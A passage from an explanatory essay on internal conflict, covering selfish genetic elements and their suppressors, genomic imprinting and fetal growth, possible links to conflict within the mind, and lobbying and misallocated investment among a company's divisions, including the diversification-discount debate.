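The left side is the distorter's gain from biased transmission, and the right side is its loss from its carriers having fewer offspring. In the model, a distorter that meets this condition spreads until every organism has two copies. Its advantage then disappears because there is no alternative version left to displace, but every organism still has the reduction in offspring, c.

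At this point a suppressor on another chromosome can spread if it reduces the organism's fitness by less than c. The size of b does not affect whether it spreads, because the suppressor has a one-half chance of reaching each offspring whether or not the distorter has an advantage. In the main version of the model, the suppressor reduces fitness only in organisms that also have the distorter. As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter keeps its disadvantages but loses its benefit, and it dies out.

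### How much conflict goes unsuppressed

Both the transmission bonus and the harm depend on how far the distorter shifts the trait. Let x be the size of the shift, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Scott and West's k). In their main example, the suppressor costs 15% of an organism's offspring, the bonus is b = 0.87x, and the harm is c = 0.9x^1.5. The harm equals the suppressor's cost when

x = (0.15/0.9)^(2/3) ≈ 0.30.

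The table applies the two conditions to distorters of different strengths.

| Strength x | Share of a carrier's offspring with the distorter | Offspring lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 3% | Spreads and stays |
| 0.2 | 59% | 8% | Spreads and stays |
| 0.3 | 63% | 15% | Spreads and stays |
| 0.4 | 67% | 23% | Spreads until a suppressor removes it |
| 0.5 | 72% | 32% | Never spreads |

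So conflict can reduce every organism's offspring by almost 15% indefinitely, because the only available remedy is slightly more harmful. Distorters stronger than about 0.47 are too harmful to spread. Without suppressors, the worst lasting loss would be about 29%, so suppression roughly halves it in this example.

Scott and West chose the 15% reduction in fitness as an illustration and think that real suppressors usually reduce it much less. They point to *Nmy*, a gene in the related fly *Drosophila simulans* that suppresses *Dox*, a gene on the X that makes males have more than 80% daughters. *Nmy* destroys the RNA copies from which the cell would make the Dox protein, which probably harms the fly very little. If a suppressor reduced fitness by only 1%, suppression in the example would start near x = 0.05, where the distorter is passed to only 52% of offspring.

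Scott and West also argue that distorters tend to evolve towards their own suppression. Stronger distorters displace weaker ones as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm, and this can take them past the point where a suppressor pays. If distorters change in small steps, they stop where

(1 − c) × db/dx = dc/dx.

In one of their simulations, b = x, c = x/2 and full suppression reduces fitness by 10%. Suppression becomes beneficial above x = 0.2, but by the formula, distorters should keep getting stronger until x = 1. In the simulation, they grew stronger and then disappeared.

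For the main example's bonus and harm, however, the same formula gives x ≈ 0.301, while suppression starts at 0.303. A distorter that evolved in small steps would stop just short of that threshold, at a harm of 14.9%, and no suppressor would spread. A larger mutation could overshoot the threshold, but whether distorters bring about their own removal depends on how quickly the harm rises with the bonus.

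### Conflict across a whole genome

New distorters can arise while older ones are still spreading, so Scott and West also modelled conflict over many generations. In Leigh's terms, which they used, the cabal is the set of genes that would gain if the organism's trait shifted in a particular direction, and the commonwealth is the rest of the genome. Cabals are usually small. The genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome would gain if males had more sons, but they make up only about 0.1% of the fly's genes. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4%.

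If suppressors and distorters spread quickly once they arise, the share of time during which a distorter is active is approximately

(θ × D)/((1 − θ) × S),

where θ is the cabal's share of the genome, D is the rate at which each gene in the cabal produces distorters, and S is the rate at which each gene in the commonwealth produces suppressors. The average shift in the trait is this share multiplied by x. The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

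In one of their examples, a genome has a million genes, and each gene has a 1 in 100 billion chance per generation of either kind of mutation. If the cabal is 4% of the genes, a new distorter arises every 2.5 million generations, and a suppressor follows about 104,000 generations later. So the trait is distorted only about 4% of the time, but each episode lasts some 10,000 years at ten generations a year, which is about right for fruit flies.

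Scott and West simulated populations of 2,000 organisms for 30,000 generations, averaging 36 runs, to allow for chance and for several distorters at once. The formula held well when the cabal was small. With large cabals, the outcome depended on how the distorters interacted. Simple distorters interfered with each other, and a suppressor of one partly blocked the others, so larger genomes had less distortion. More sophisticated distorters, each of which needed its own suppressor, produced more distortion in larger genomes.

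Sex-ratio distorters provide good evidence for the theory. Populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distorters tend to have stronger suppression. Suppressors also evolved in laboratory populations of two fly species after researchers introduced a driving X chromosome. In another case, a suppressor spread throughout a wild population in about five generations.

### Where the theory applies

Scott and West exclude SD from their theory, although its suppressors look like a clear example of what the theory describes. SD gains by killing rival sperm and does not need to change any trait of the fly. If a mutation made SD carriers healthier without weakening the drive, SD would benefit along with every other gene, so selection on SD and selection on the rest of the genome do not persistently favor different values of any trait. SD would also stop killing sperm if it took over completely, because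 no sperm would have enough Responder repeats to be vulnerable, whereas a trait distorter keeps shifting the trait after it has taken over. SD's other costs would remain, including the sterility of many males with two copies.

This is a good reason not to apply the whole model to SD, but part of the model still applies. While SD is rare, killing sperm reduces the number of offspring a male has, so his other genes benefit from any suppressor that prevents a greater loss than it causes. The difference between 225 and 104 offspring shows how large the prevented loss can be. The fly evidence therefore supports Leigh's general argument, although it can't be used to test Scott and West's predictions about traits.

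A more serious limitation is the theory's assumption that suitable mutations will arise. If suppressors are ten times as rare per gene, the formula above gives an active distorter 42% of the time instead of 4%. If no mutation can block a particular distorter, the size of the majority makes no difference. This may be true of the t haplotype and the driving X of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome* that the long survival of such unsuppressed chromosomes contradicts what theory predicts.

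SD may be easier to block. Its faulty protein interferes with a basic process in the cell, and changes to many different genes can make the drive stronger or weaker. The suppressor that Chang and colleagues mapped on the X does not explain the suppression in most of the other strains with strong suppressors there, so the population must have several. Some flies may have had suppressors before SD reached them, since suppressors are also common in Texas populations without SD, though not in Japanese populations without it.

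Some suppressors evolve from the driver they suppress. *Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox*, and a rearrangement within the copy turned it into a source of small RNAs that silence the original. Suppressors in maize and yeast seem to have arisen from drivers in similar ways, according to a 2026 review by Presgraves and colleagues. Biologists cannot yet predict which drivers will produce suppressors.

### A limited cost and a continuing conflict

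Selection can limit the harm that internal conflict does to an organism without ending the conflict. If a suppressor of a selfish genetic element arises, selection favours it only when the element does more harm than blocking it would. An element that does less harm than that can persist.

The limit applies to each element separately, so the total loss can still be large. Suppose that every suppressor reduces offspring by 1% and that a genome contains 20 elements, each of which reduces offspring by 0.9% through a different trait. Selection would not favor any of the suppressors, because each does more harm than the element it suppresses, yet together the elements reduce offspring by about 17% (1 − 0.991^20). Scott and West's simulations do not include such losses, because they model a single trait that only the strongest active distorter can shift.

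Even effective suppression does not always eliminate the distorter. It does in Scott and West's main model, but in a variant where the suppressor is always switched on, the distorter survives with no effect. It can become active again if it reaches an organism without the suppressor. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, explain that biologists often discover such elements by crossing different populations or species, because the hybrids can inherit an element without its suppressor.

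Observers can also mistake an ongoing conflict for a resolved one. Biologists long regarded *Stellate*, a sex-ratio driver in *D. melanogaster*, as a relic that other genes had largely silenced. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes new experiments indicating that *Stellate* is still active in wild populations.

Suppression can favour new forms of drive, since a version of SD that gets around the local suppressors has an advantage. Of the 12 African SD chromosomes that Presgraves and colleagues found in 2009, ten were of a single type with two overlapping inversions. Males pass this type to practically all their offspring. The ten were identical at every sequenced site across 39% of the chromosome's length, so the type must have spread over the continent very recently. The two chromosomes without inversions had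 little or no drive left. Either better drive or escape from suppressors could explain the new type's success, and the evidence does not show which.

Similar replacements have happened elsewhere. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues cite two long-term studies in which one type of SD displaced another within 30 years. In at least one study, the overall frequency of SD hardly changed.

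## Maternal and paternal genes in conflict over fetal growth

The t haplotype and SD spread by getting into more than half of a male's offspring, but genes in one body can conflict even when each has an equal chance of being inherited. A gene can leave copies through its carrier's relatives as well as its carrier's offspring, and an animal's maternal relatives may not be related to it through its father. In mammals, the best-studied result is a conflict over how much a fetus takes from its mother.

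### Why the parent of origin matters

Animals generally use both copies of a gene, one from each parent, to about the same extent. But Ågren and Patten report that for a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from, and often one copy is silent. Biologists call this genomic imprinting. A parent's body adds chemical marks to the DNA in its eggs or sperm, and the marks last for the offspring's whole life. The offspring puts new marks on the DNA in its own eggs or sperm. So if a gene works only when it comes from the father, a woman uses the copy she got from her father, but that copy is silent in any child who inherits it from her.

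An animal with two active copies of a gene usually has a backup if one is faulty. Imprinting silences one copy, which removes that backup. The leading explanation for why imprinting evolved despite this disadvantage is the biologist David Haig's kinship theory.

Suppose that a fetus can take extra food from its mother. The food adds B to the number of offspring the fetus will eventually have, and takes C from the number that its mother's later young will have. A gene's relatedness to a later sibling, r, is the chance that the sibling inherits a copy of it from the same parent. For a gene from the mother, r is 1/2. For a gene from the father, it is 1/2 if the sibling has the same father and 0 if not, so on average it lies somewhere between. Taking the food increases the gene's copies if

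B > rC.

Let B be 1 and C be 3, and suppose the later siblings all have other fathers. A gene from the mother then loses on balance, because B is less than C/2 (1 < 1.5). A gene from the father gains, because it has no copies in those siblings to lose. An unimprinted gene, which acts the same way whichever parent it came from, has an average relatedness of 1/4 and also gains, because B is more than C/4 (1 > 0.75). The mother's own genes gain from generosity only if B > C, the strictest of the four conditions, because each is equally likely to be in any of her young. Haig explains this in *Troubled sleep* (2014), which draws on Robert Trivers's theory of conflict between parents and offspring.

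This difference in relatedness can eventually silence one copy of a gene, through a process biologists call "the loudest voice prevails". *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose a gene promotes growth, and its two copies each make 45 units of product, for a total of 90. Paternal copies do best when the total is 100, and maternal copies when it is 80. Selection raises the paternal copy's output to 55, which brings the total to 100, then cuts the maternal copy's output to 25, which brings it down to 80. The paternal copy then rises to 75, the maternal copy falls to 5, and the paternal copy rises to 95. The maternal copy would now have to make −15 units to bring the total back to 80, so it stops at zero, and the paternal copy settles at 100. If the gene restrains growth, the paternal copy is silenced instead.

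According to Ågren and Patten, population geneticists have found this kind of reasoning unsatisfying because it skips the intermediate genetic steps and ignores how the two copies of a gene interact. The geneticists' own models confirm that imprinting can evolve when relatedness differs between the mother's and father's sides, but these models need narrow assumptions, such as that every female mates with exactly two males.

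### A growth gene and its opponent

Two mouse genes fit the theory closely. *Igf2*, which is active only when it comes from the father, makes a growth factor that stimulates cell division in most fetal tissues. *Igf2r*, which is active only when it comes from the mother, makes a protein that binds this growth factor and breaks it down. Spurrett reports in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* that mice are smaller than normal when *Igf2* is inactive, and larger when both copies are active. Losing *Igf2r* should also increase growth, since less of the growth factor would be broken down. When both genes work normally, their effects largely cancel out.

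So the mouse makes both a growth factor and a protein that destroys it. An organism whose genes all had the same interests could presumably reach the same size by making less of each. The theory doesn't match every species, though, since both copies of *Igf2r* are active in primates.

Experiments on whole embryos also support the theory. Mouse embryos die if all their genetic material comes from sperm or all of it from eggs, but their cells can survive if researchers mix them with cells from normal embryos. Eric Keverne and colleagues found in 1996 that mice with more father-only cells had larger bodies and smaller brains than normal, while mice with more mother-only cells had smaller bodies and larger brains. The theory predicts the difference in body size, since a larger fetus takes more from its mother, but it doesn't explain the difference in brain size as simply.

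### Near-normal growth, fragile development

Kennedy and Higginson's model shows how a fetus can grow normally despite this conflict. A fetus takes a share y of some disputed food, and its mother's next offspring gets the rest. Extra food helps less and less, so a share y adds 1 − (1 − y)² to the fitness (expected reproductive success) of whichever offspring gets it. A gene in the fetus does best when

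y = 1/(1 + r).

Maternal genes therefore do best when the fetus takes 2/3. If the next offspring has another father, paternal genes do best when the fetus takes everything, and unimprinted genes do best at 4/5.

In the model, maternal and paternal genes can each shift the fetus's share by making more of some product. Making the product also harms the fetus, and the harm rises with the square of the two sides' average effort. In the simplest version, both sides act at the same time and the next offspring gains nothing from harm to the fetus. The fetus then ends up with a share of 4/5, which is the best share for an unimprinted gene.

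This happens because each side stops adding effort when a little more would cost as much as it gains. The two sides are in the same body and bear the same cost, so at that point they must also have the same amount to gain from pushing further. Any change in the share would therefore help one side as much as it hurt the other.

The fetus takes the same amount of food as if its genes agreed, but the conflict still harms it. By the model's equations, it loses 1/(225λ) units of fitness, where λ measures how dangerous a given effort is. With λ at 0.1, the loss is about 0.044 units, compared with the 0.96 the fetus gains from the food. If effort were three times as dangerous, the loss would be a third as large, because the two sides would make much less effort.

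These results depend on the assumptions. If the next offspring can recover everything that the fetus loses, maternal genes lose less from harm to the fetus, and the share falls to 3/4. The share also changes if one side can act earlier in development. Nobody has measured how quickly the danger rises with effort in a real fetus.

Kennedy and Higginson describe several ways such conflict could make development fragile. Making large amounts of a gene product may disturb other traits, and highly active genes often vary more in their output. In *Pathology from evolutionary conflict*, Frank and Crespi emphasize a different danger, which is that strong opposing forces produce a precarious balance. Suppose one gene adds 10 units of growth and another removes 5. If the restraining gene loses a tenth of its effect, growth rises from 5 units to 5.5. If the conflict has escalated to 50 against 45, growth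 is still 5 units, but the same one-tenth loss raises it to 9.5.

People with Prader-Willi syndrome lack working paternal copies of a particular cluster of imprinted genes, for example because part of the chromosome inherited from the father is missing or because both copies of the chromosome came from the mother. The maternal copies of some of these genes are normally silent, so they cannot make up for the loss. Babies with the syndrome tend to have a low birth weight, cry weakly and suck poorly. This fits the kinship theory, which predicts that paternal genes increase a baby's demands on its mother.

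After weaning, however, people with the syndrome tend to overeat and become obese, which is harder to explain. Care by fathers may be relevant. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* takes account of the father's later offspring, each of which has a one-half chance of carrying a given paternal gene. Paternal genes could therefore gain if a child takes less of the food its father provides. Biologists still disagree about how to interpret the syndrome. It is at most an indirect result of the conflict, because the immediate cause is a genetic fault, though the conflict may be why there is no working backup copy.

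### Other explanations of imprinting

If imprinting evolved for a reason other than conflict, it would tell us little about internal conflict. One alternative is that imprinting helps sons inherit what works for males and daughters what works for females. *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* explains that a father has reproduced successfully as a male, so a son may do better by using his father's version of a gene. In some cases this predicts that sons will use only the father's copy of a gene and daughters only the mother's. Imprinting sometimes depends on the offspring's sex, but Spurrett notes that this is not its main pattern. The idea also doesn't explain why *Igf2* and *Igf2r* have opposite effects on growth.

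Another idea is that silent copies preserve genetic variety by hiding it from selection until the environment changes. Discover's *The evolutionary context of genomic imprinting* objects that copies do not stay hidden for long. If a gene is silent when it comes from the mother, the chance that it passes only through mothers for five generations is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The active copy is also more exposed to selection than usual, because no second active copy masks its effects.

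A third proposal, the ovarian time-bomb hypothesis, is that mothers silence some growth genes to stop unfertilized eggs from developing into tumours. This might account for genes like *Igf2*, but it does not explain why fathers silence *Igf2r*, and it does not apply to plants.

The kinship theory explains more of the pattern than any of these alternatives. It does not explain every imprinted gene, and Spurrett accepts that it may never explain some of them.

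### Conflict without unfair inheritance

In *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, Gardner and Ubeda (2017) sort conflicts between genes into three kinds, including origin and destination conflicts. Imprinting is an origin conflict, in which genes differ in their relatedness to the carrier's parents, siblings and other non-descendants. The t haplotype and SD are involved in destination conflicts, because they and their rivals have different chances of reaching the carrier's offspring.

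Genes are in a situation conflict when they are found in different circumstances. A male has one X chromosome and a female has two, so an X-linked gene is in a male only a third of the time, while genes on most other chromosomes are in males half the time. Suppose that an ornament lowers every animal's fitness by C but raises a male's by B through mating. A gene on an ordinary chromosome gains from producing the ornament if C/B is below 1/2, but a gene on the X gains only if C/B is below 1/3, so the two conflict when C/B is between those values.

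Imprinting raises a difficulty for the coherence argument that drive does not. A driving chromosome gains from selection within the organism, and selection between organisms works against it. But imprinted genes have the same one-half chance of reaching each offspring as other genes. Gardner and Ubeda explain that conflict over imprinted genes can come entirely from selection between organisms, since some organisms are relatives that share genes. *Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* works out the mathematical link between this selection and the genes' separate interests. Stronger selection between organisms therefore need not remove the conflict, because that selection can be its cause.

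### How divided is the fetus?

Conflict can be intense without doing much harm. Rautiala and Gardner (2023) measure its intensity by whether changes that suit one side also suit the other. The intensity is at its maximum of 1 anywhere between the two sides' optima, because any move towards one optimum is a move away from the other. In the food example, this range is where the fetus takes between 2/3 and all of the food. Below 2/3, both sides gain if the fetus takes more.

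Patten's *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality* describes two other measures. Trait unity falls as the parts of a whole differ more in what would be best for them. Fitness unity falls as their conflict could do more harm, and when it is low, the conflict threatens the whole's ability to act as a single optimizing agent.

The food example shows how a large disagreement can cause only a small loss of fitness, although these figures are a simple illustration and do not come from Patten's formulas. The two sides' optima differ by a third of the disputed food. At the unimprinted optimum of 4/5, the fetus's fitness from the food, plus a quarter of its sibling's, is 1.05. This would fall to 1.00 if the paternal genes had complete control, a loss of about 5%, and to 1.03 if the maternal genes did, a loss of about 2%. Both percentages would be smaller if we included the fitness that does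 not depend on this food.

The losses to each side are larger. If paternal genes control the share, maternal genes lose 14% of what they could have gained, and paternal genes lose 11% if maternal genes control it. So each side has a good deal to gain by competing for control, even though the whole loses little whichever side wins. These figures leave out the harm from the competition itself.

*The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) argues that imprinted genes are too few to pull growth far from the offspring's own optimum, because the unimprinted majority also shapes growth. Scott and West likewise expect the rest of the genome to suppress selfish elements. Haig gives the majority less weight in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise*. He argues that when an animal deals with its relatives, there may be no group of genes large enough to prevail, so the organism is better understood as an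 arbiter between competing interests.

The majority argument seems stronger for fetal size than for the fragility of fetal development. Unimprinted genes could restore normal growth while leaving *Igf2* and *Igf2r* working against each other. *The Strategic Reference Gene* itself acknowledges that imprinting may persist after its effects on the organism have disappeared.

### From genes to minds

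Haig has suggested that conflict between genes might also produce conflict within a person. He asked why some decisions take effort in a 2006 essay that Spurrett examines in detail. A computer designed to maximize fitness would calculate the value of each option and choose the highest. Haig thought some inner conflict may be only apparent, and some may come from limits on how well evolution can design a brain. But some might be real conflict between parts of the mind with different goals, and imprinted genes could be a source of it.

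In the mixed mouse embryos, cells with only the father's genes were relatively common in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger and other basic drives, while cells with only the mother's genes contributed more to the cortex. Haig saw a possible mechanism in this division and speculated that the old contrast between passion and reason might roughly follow it.

Spurrett replies that conflict between genes does not predict inconsistent behaviour. If paternal genes make a baby cry more and maternal genes make it cry less, the baby still ends up with some definite tendency to cry. This may differ from the tendency that would best serve its genome as a whole, but the baby's tendencies could still be consistent with one another. Spurrett thinks Haig conflates inconsistency with failing to serve the whole genome best.

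Spurrett is right about the distinction, but a definite tendency can be incoherent, just as a committee can have circular preferences even though every vote has a definite result. So the crying example shows only that conflict between genes doesn't have to make behaviour incoherent. Whether it does depends on how the brain combines the genes' influences.

Spurrett's argument about mechanisms is more convincing here. If the brain gives every option a score, imprinted genes can change how much weight hunger or comfort has in that score. As long as those weights stay fixed, the animal still chooses by a single ranking, even if the genes conflicted strongly while its brain was developing.

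Many psychologists think that the brain has several systems for choosing, such as one for habits and another for planning. These systems can favour different actions without serving different interests. Similarly, the body's separate sensors for heat and cold push behaviour in opposite directions, but both help keep the body at the right temperature. Spurrett doubts that imprinted genes could build subagents of their own, because imprinting works by changing how active particular genes are. But he thinks they could enlarge one existing system at another's expense, if the enlarged system's usual effects on behaviour favoured genes from one parent.

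This leaves part of Haig's proposal intact. Imprinted genes do affect the brain and behaviour, and an animal's genes may not share a single interest that its behaviour could serve. The evidence for a link to effortful decisions is much weaker, and Haig wrote that biologists knew too little about the brain findings for anything but "wild speculations". Better evidence would be a finding that altering an imprinted gene made an animal's choices less consistent. Spurrett cites effects on maternal care, suckling and perhaps crying, all of which could come from a change in how strongly an animal tends to do these things.

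## Companies whose divisions compete for money

Economists applied the selection argument to companies decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argues that markets favour firms that suit current conditions, whether or not their managers understand why. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon everyone still travelling is on that road.

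Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns. A business that does anything else, he said, tends to lose resources and can last only if someone supplies more from outside. On this view, economists can treat a firm as one agent with one aim, however its managers make decisions.

Alchian's own standard was lower. A firm survives if it makes a profit, and for that it has to be better than its actual competitors, which may be far from perfect. If every large company in an industry loses 5% of its output to feuds between divisions, the feuds put none of them at a disadvantage. Friedman's exception for outside resources also matters, because a division of a large company can often draw on the profits of the other divisions.

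### The firm as a coalition

James March described the business firm as a political coalition in 1962, and he and Richard Cyert developed the idea in a book the following year. *Content and process* (2023), a review of the research that followed, explains that the members of this coalition have different goals and keep renegotiating the firm's priorities. They can be managers, departments, investors or suppliers, and in large German companies workers even elect some of the directors. No contract can settle every future disagreement in advance, so Cyert and March thought that firms never fully resolve their conflicts. They described four devices that let a firm function anyway:

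- Local rationality: each department pursues its own goal within its own area. The sales department tries to raise sales and the factory tries to cut costs, and nobody has to rank the two.
- Acceptable-level decision rules: a plan only has to meet each department's target, such as 95% of orders on time and a cost below $40 per unit. Several plans may meet both targets even if no plan is best for both departments.
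- Attention to goals in turn: the firm deals with one department's problem now and another's later.
- Slack: the firm has more resources than it strictly needs, so it can grant demands that would otherwise be incompatible.

A firm that attends to its goals one at a time can behave incoherently. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, give the example of a firm that first smooths production and later satisfies its customers. Suppose a furniture maker drops half its models in January because the factory loses time switching between them, then restores them in June because customers complain. If each change costs $200,000 and conditions are the same as before, the firm has paid $400,000 to end up where it started, like the agent in the money pump. But making both changes was still cheaper than settling the question for good if that would have meant a fight costing $1 million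 in lost work.

Firms have slack only when competition is mild enough to leave them spare resources. When slack runs out, conflicts that money had hidden can surface, but a threat to the whole firm can also settle them. *Content and process* describes a 2019 study by Gaba and Greve of how airlines changed their fleets. Replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive, so safety and profit conflict in the short run. Unprofitable airlines nevertheless responded to safety problems more strongly than profitable ones did. Gaba and Greve's explanation is that an accident could put a weak airline out of business, so its managers put whatever seems essential to survival first.

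### The cost of lobbying

None of these devices stops people from trying to get more for their own part of the company. In a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. Employees spend time lobbying or polishing their credentials instead of doing their jobs. Executives make worse decisions because employees slant the information they pass on. Companies also adopt rules to discourage lobbying, and those rules would be wasteful if nobody lobbied.

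A chief executive can't ignore all lobbying, because the people who know most about a division are often the ones with most to gain or lose from a decision about it. Promises don't solve the problem either. Suppose a company announces that it will promote its most productive worker. When it fills the job, it will do better to promote whoever is best qualified for it. The workers can foresee this, so they spend their time on qualifications. Milgrom and Roberts argue that influence costs arise even when executives are honest and competent, as they are in this example, because the costs come from the power to intervene and not only from its misuse.

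Like the suppressors in Scott and West's model, the available remedies have drawbacks. Milgrom and Roberts mention Japanese firms that promote largely by seniority, which leaves employees less to lobby for but can put a less able person in an important job. Some universities require each school to cover its expenses from its own income. This stops schools from taking money from the common budget, but it also prevents worthwhile transfers. Powell argues in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* that such rigid practices can be a firm's best choice even when they look inefficient, so an observer may mistake a rule that limits lobbying for bad management.

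A company can also get rid of a division that causes trouble, which a mouse cannot do with chromosome 17. Managers of a loss-making subsidiary have a strong incentive to press for subsidies, and Milgrom and Roberts think this is one reason companies often spin off such units.

Milgrom and Roberts use a failed takeover to illustrate the opposite move. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate (a company with several unrelated businesses) in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses tied to production. A Tenneco executive said the company had to apply "the same standard of compensation to everyone". Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives saw a chance to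 cut generous pay, or that its other divisions wanted the same deal. Before the takeover, neither group had any say in Houston's pay.

### Paying a manager with investment

Lobbying wastes time, but it doesn't have to send investment to the wrong division. A chief executive who wants to run a large empire presumably also wants it to be valuable, so they have a reason to put money where it will earn most. If the manager of a weak division threatens to leave, a cash bonus can persuade them to stay without changing any division's investment budget. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein try to explain why companies might overfund weak divisions anyway.

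In their model, managers can spend time raising their profile outside the company, for example by giving speeches at industry conventions, which makes a threat to leave more credible. Managers of weak divisions lose least by doing this, because their ordinary work produces less. The chief executive then has to offer them something to stay. But the chief executive is also hired by the shareholders, and may personally lose less by giving a manager a larger investment budget than by giving them cash.

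Suppose a company has $100 million to invest in two divisions, one strong and one weak. An investment of $I million produces output worth $20√I million in the strong division and $15√I million in the weak one. Total output is highest when an extra dollar would add the same amount in either division. That happens when the strong division gets $64 million and the weak one $36 million. They then produce $160 million and $90 million, or $250 million in total. Suppose also that running a division is worth 1% of its output to its manager, in perks and prestige. The job is then worth $1.6 million to the strong division's manager and $0.9 million to the weak one's.

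Now each manager gets an outside offer worth $1.05 million. The strong division's manager stays anyway. The company can keep the weak division's manager by paying a bonus of $150,000 or by expanding the division until 1% of its output is $1.05 million. The expansion takes an investment of 49, since 15√49 = 105. The strong division then gets 51 and produces about 142.8, so total output falls to 247.8.

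The company has given up $2.2 million of output to save a $150,000 bonus, but the chief executive may still gain. If her job is worth 1% of the company's output to her, the lost output costs her about $22,000. If the bonus would have come from a fund she can spend as she likes, saving it leaves her about $128,000 better off overall.

The company in this example loses less than 1% of its output because the two divisions don't differ much in strength. Even an equal split of the money would lose only 1%. If the weak division produced just 5√I, an equal split would lose 14% of what the company could have produced. Scharfstein and Stein therefore predict the most waste in companies whose divisions differ greatly in strength and whose chief executives have weak incentives to care about profit.

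Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, also predict that differences between divisions cause waste, but for another reason. In their model, divisions can cooperate or look after themselves. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of an earlier version, uses Gucci's handbags and perfumes as an example. Either division could raise its own profits by lowering quality, but this would hurt the brand they share. Headquarters can persuade a weaker division to cooperate by moving money to it from a stronger one. When divisions are similar, money still goes to the better opportunities, but when they differ enough it can go to the least efficient division.

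The models differ on whether such a transfer is wasteful. In Rajan and colleagues' model, the transfer is needed for cooperation, and the company would do worse without it. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the shareholders would rather pay cash but have no way to require it.

### What happens to investment

Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, looked for such transfers in 165 companies that were diversified conglomerates in 1979. He measured each industry's prospects by Tobin's q, the market value of firms relative to the cost of replacing their assets. In high-q manufacturing industries, the conglomerates' divisions tended to invest less than independent firms in the same industry, and in low-q industries they tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger in small divisions. It was also stronger in companies whose top managers owned little of the stock,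 which fits the idea that executives were saving themselves trouble at the shareholders' expense.

This comparison isn't conclusive, because a conglomerate's division may differ from an independent firm in ways that justify investing more or less. In 2002, Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein made a closer comparison by following divisions before and after their parent companies spun them off as independent firms. After the split, investment responded more to prospects in the division's industry, tending to rise where q was high and fall where q was low. The change appeared mainly when the division and its parent had been in unrelated industries. Parent companies choose which divisions to spin off, so the sample may contain unusually bad cases, but the study compares the same businesses with and without rivals for the same budget.

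### Do diversified companies sell for less?

Misdirected investment should make a company less valuable. Economists estimate the loss by comparing a diversified company's market value with what its parts might be worth alone. Suppose a company has $300 million of sales in an industry where independent firms are typically worth 1.5 times their sales, and $100 million in another where they are worth twice their sales. The parts would be worth $450 million + $200 million = $650 million. If investors value the whole company at $560 million, it trades at a discount of about 14%.

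Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, found an average loss in value from diversification of 13% to 15% between 1986 and 1991. The loss was smaller when a company's businesses were in related industries, and subsidies between divisions contributed to it. Rajan and colleagues found an average discount of 9.6% in data from 1979 to 1993, and greater differences between a company's divisions went with a lower value. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, note that the usual methods imply total losses of over $800 billion for 1995.

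But diversification may not have caused the discount. Companies that choose to diversify may already be doing badly. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, corrected for this choice in three ways, and the discount shrank every time and sometimes became a premium. Graham and colleagues found that at least half of the discount arose because diversifying companies had bought businesses that were already trading at a discount.

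The data on divisions are also unreliable, because companies decide how to group their activities into the segments they report to investors. *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (Villalonga, 2004) compared these reports with US census records of individual workplaces for the same firms between 1989 and 1996. The average firm reported 1.7 segments but was active in 7.9 industries. Diversified firms showed a discount in the segment data but a premium in the census data. Villalonga offers two explanations, which could both be true. Companies may group their activities in ways that make segments look worse than they are. There may also be a discount for unrelated businesses and a premium for related ones, and the census data include many more related businesses than the segment data do.

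More recent work attributes most of the discount to the choice of firms for comparison. Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, use data from 1977 to 2016 and find that the standard method compares diversified companies with firms that are younger and, on average, a fifteenth of their size. Small, young firms usually have a higher value relative to their sales. A company with $400 million in sales is typically worth 1.60 times its sales, while one with $200 million is worth 1.78 times. Comparing a company with two equal divisions to two firms half its size therefore produces a discount of about 10% that is unrelated to how the company is run.

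Hund and colleagues tested this by applying the standard method to large single-business firms. These firms had almost the same discount, although they have no second business to subsidize. When they compared companies of similar size and age, diversified ones traded at a premium. That comparison ignores the industries of individual divisions, so they also combined the two methods, giving more weight to the set of comparison firms whose share prices moved more like the company's own. The discount was then zero. Hund and colleagues disagree with Campa and Kedia about the cause, because correcting for the choice to diversify left the standard discount almost unchanged in Hund and colleagues' larger sample.

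The original figure of 13% to 15% is therefore a poor estimate of what internal conflict costs. Conflict can reduce a company's value even when the discount is zero, because the discount combines the cost of conflict with the benefits of being one company, such as a shared brand or access to another division's cash when banks stop lending. If those benefits add $50 million to a company's value and conflict takes away $50 million, the company trades at no discount, but its shareholders would still gain $50 million if the conflict ended.

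### How much inefficiency competition allows

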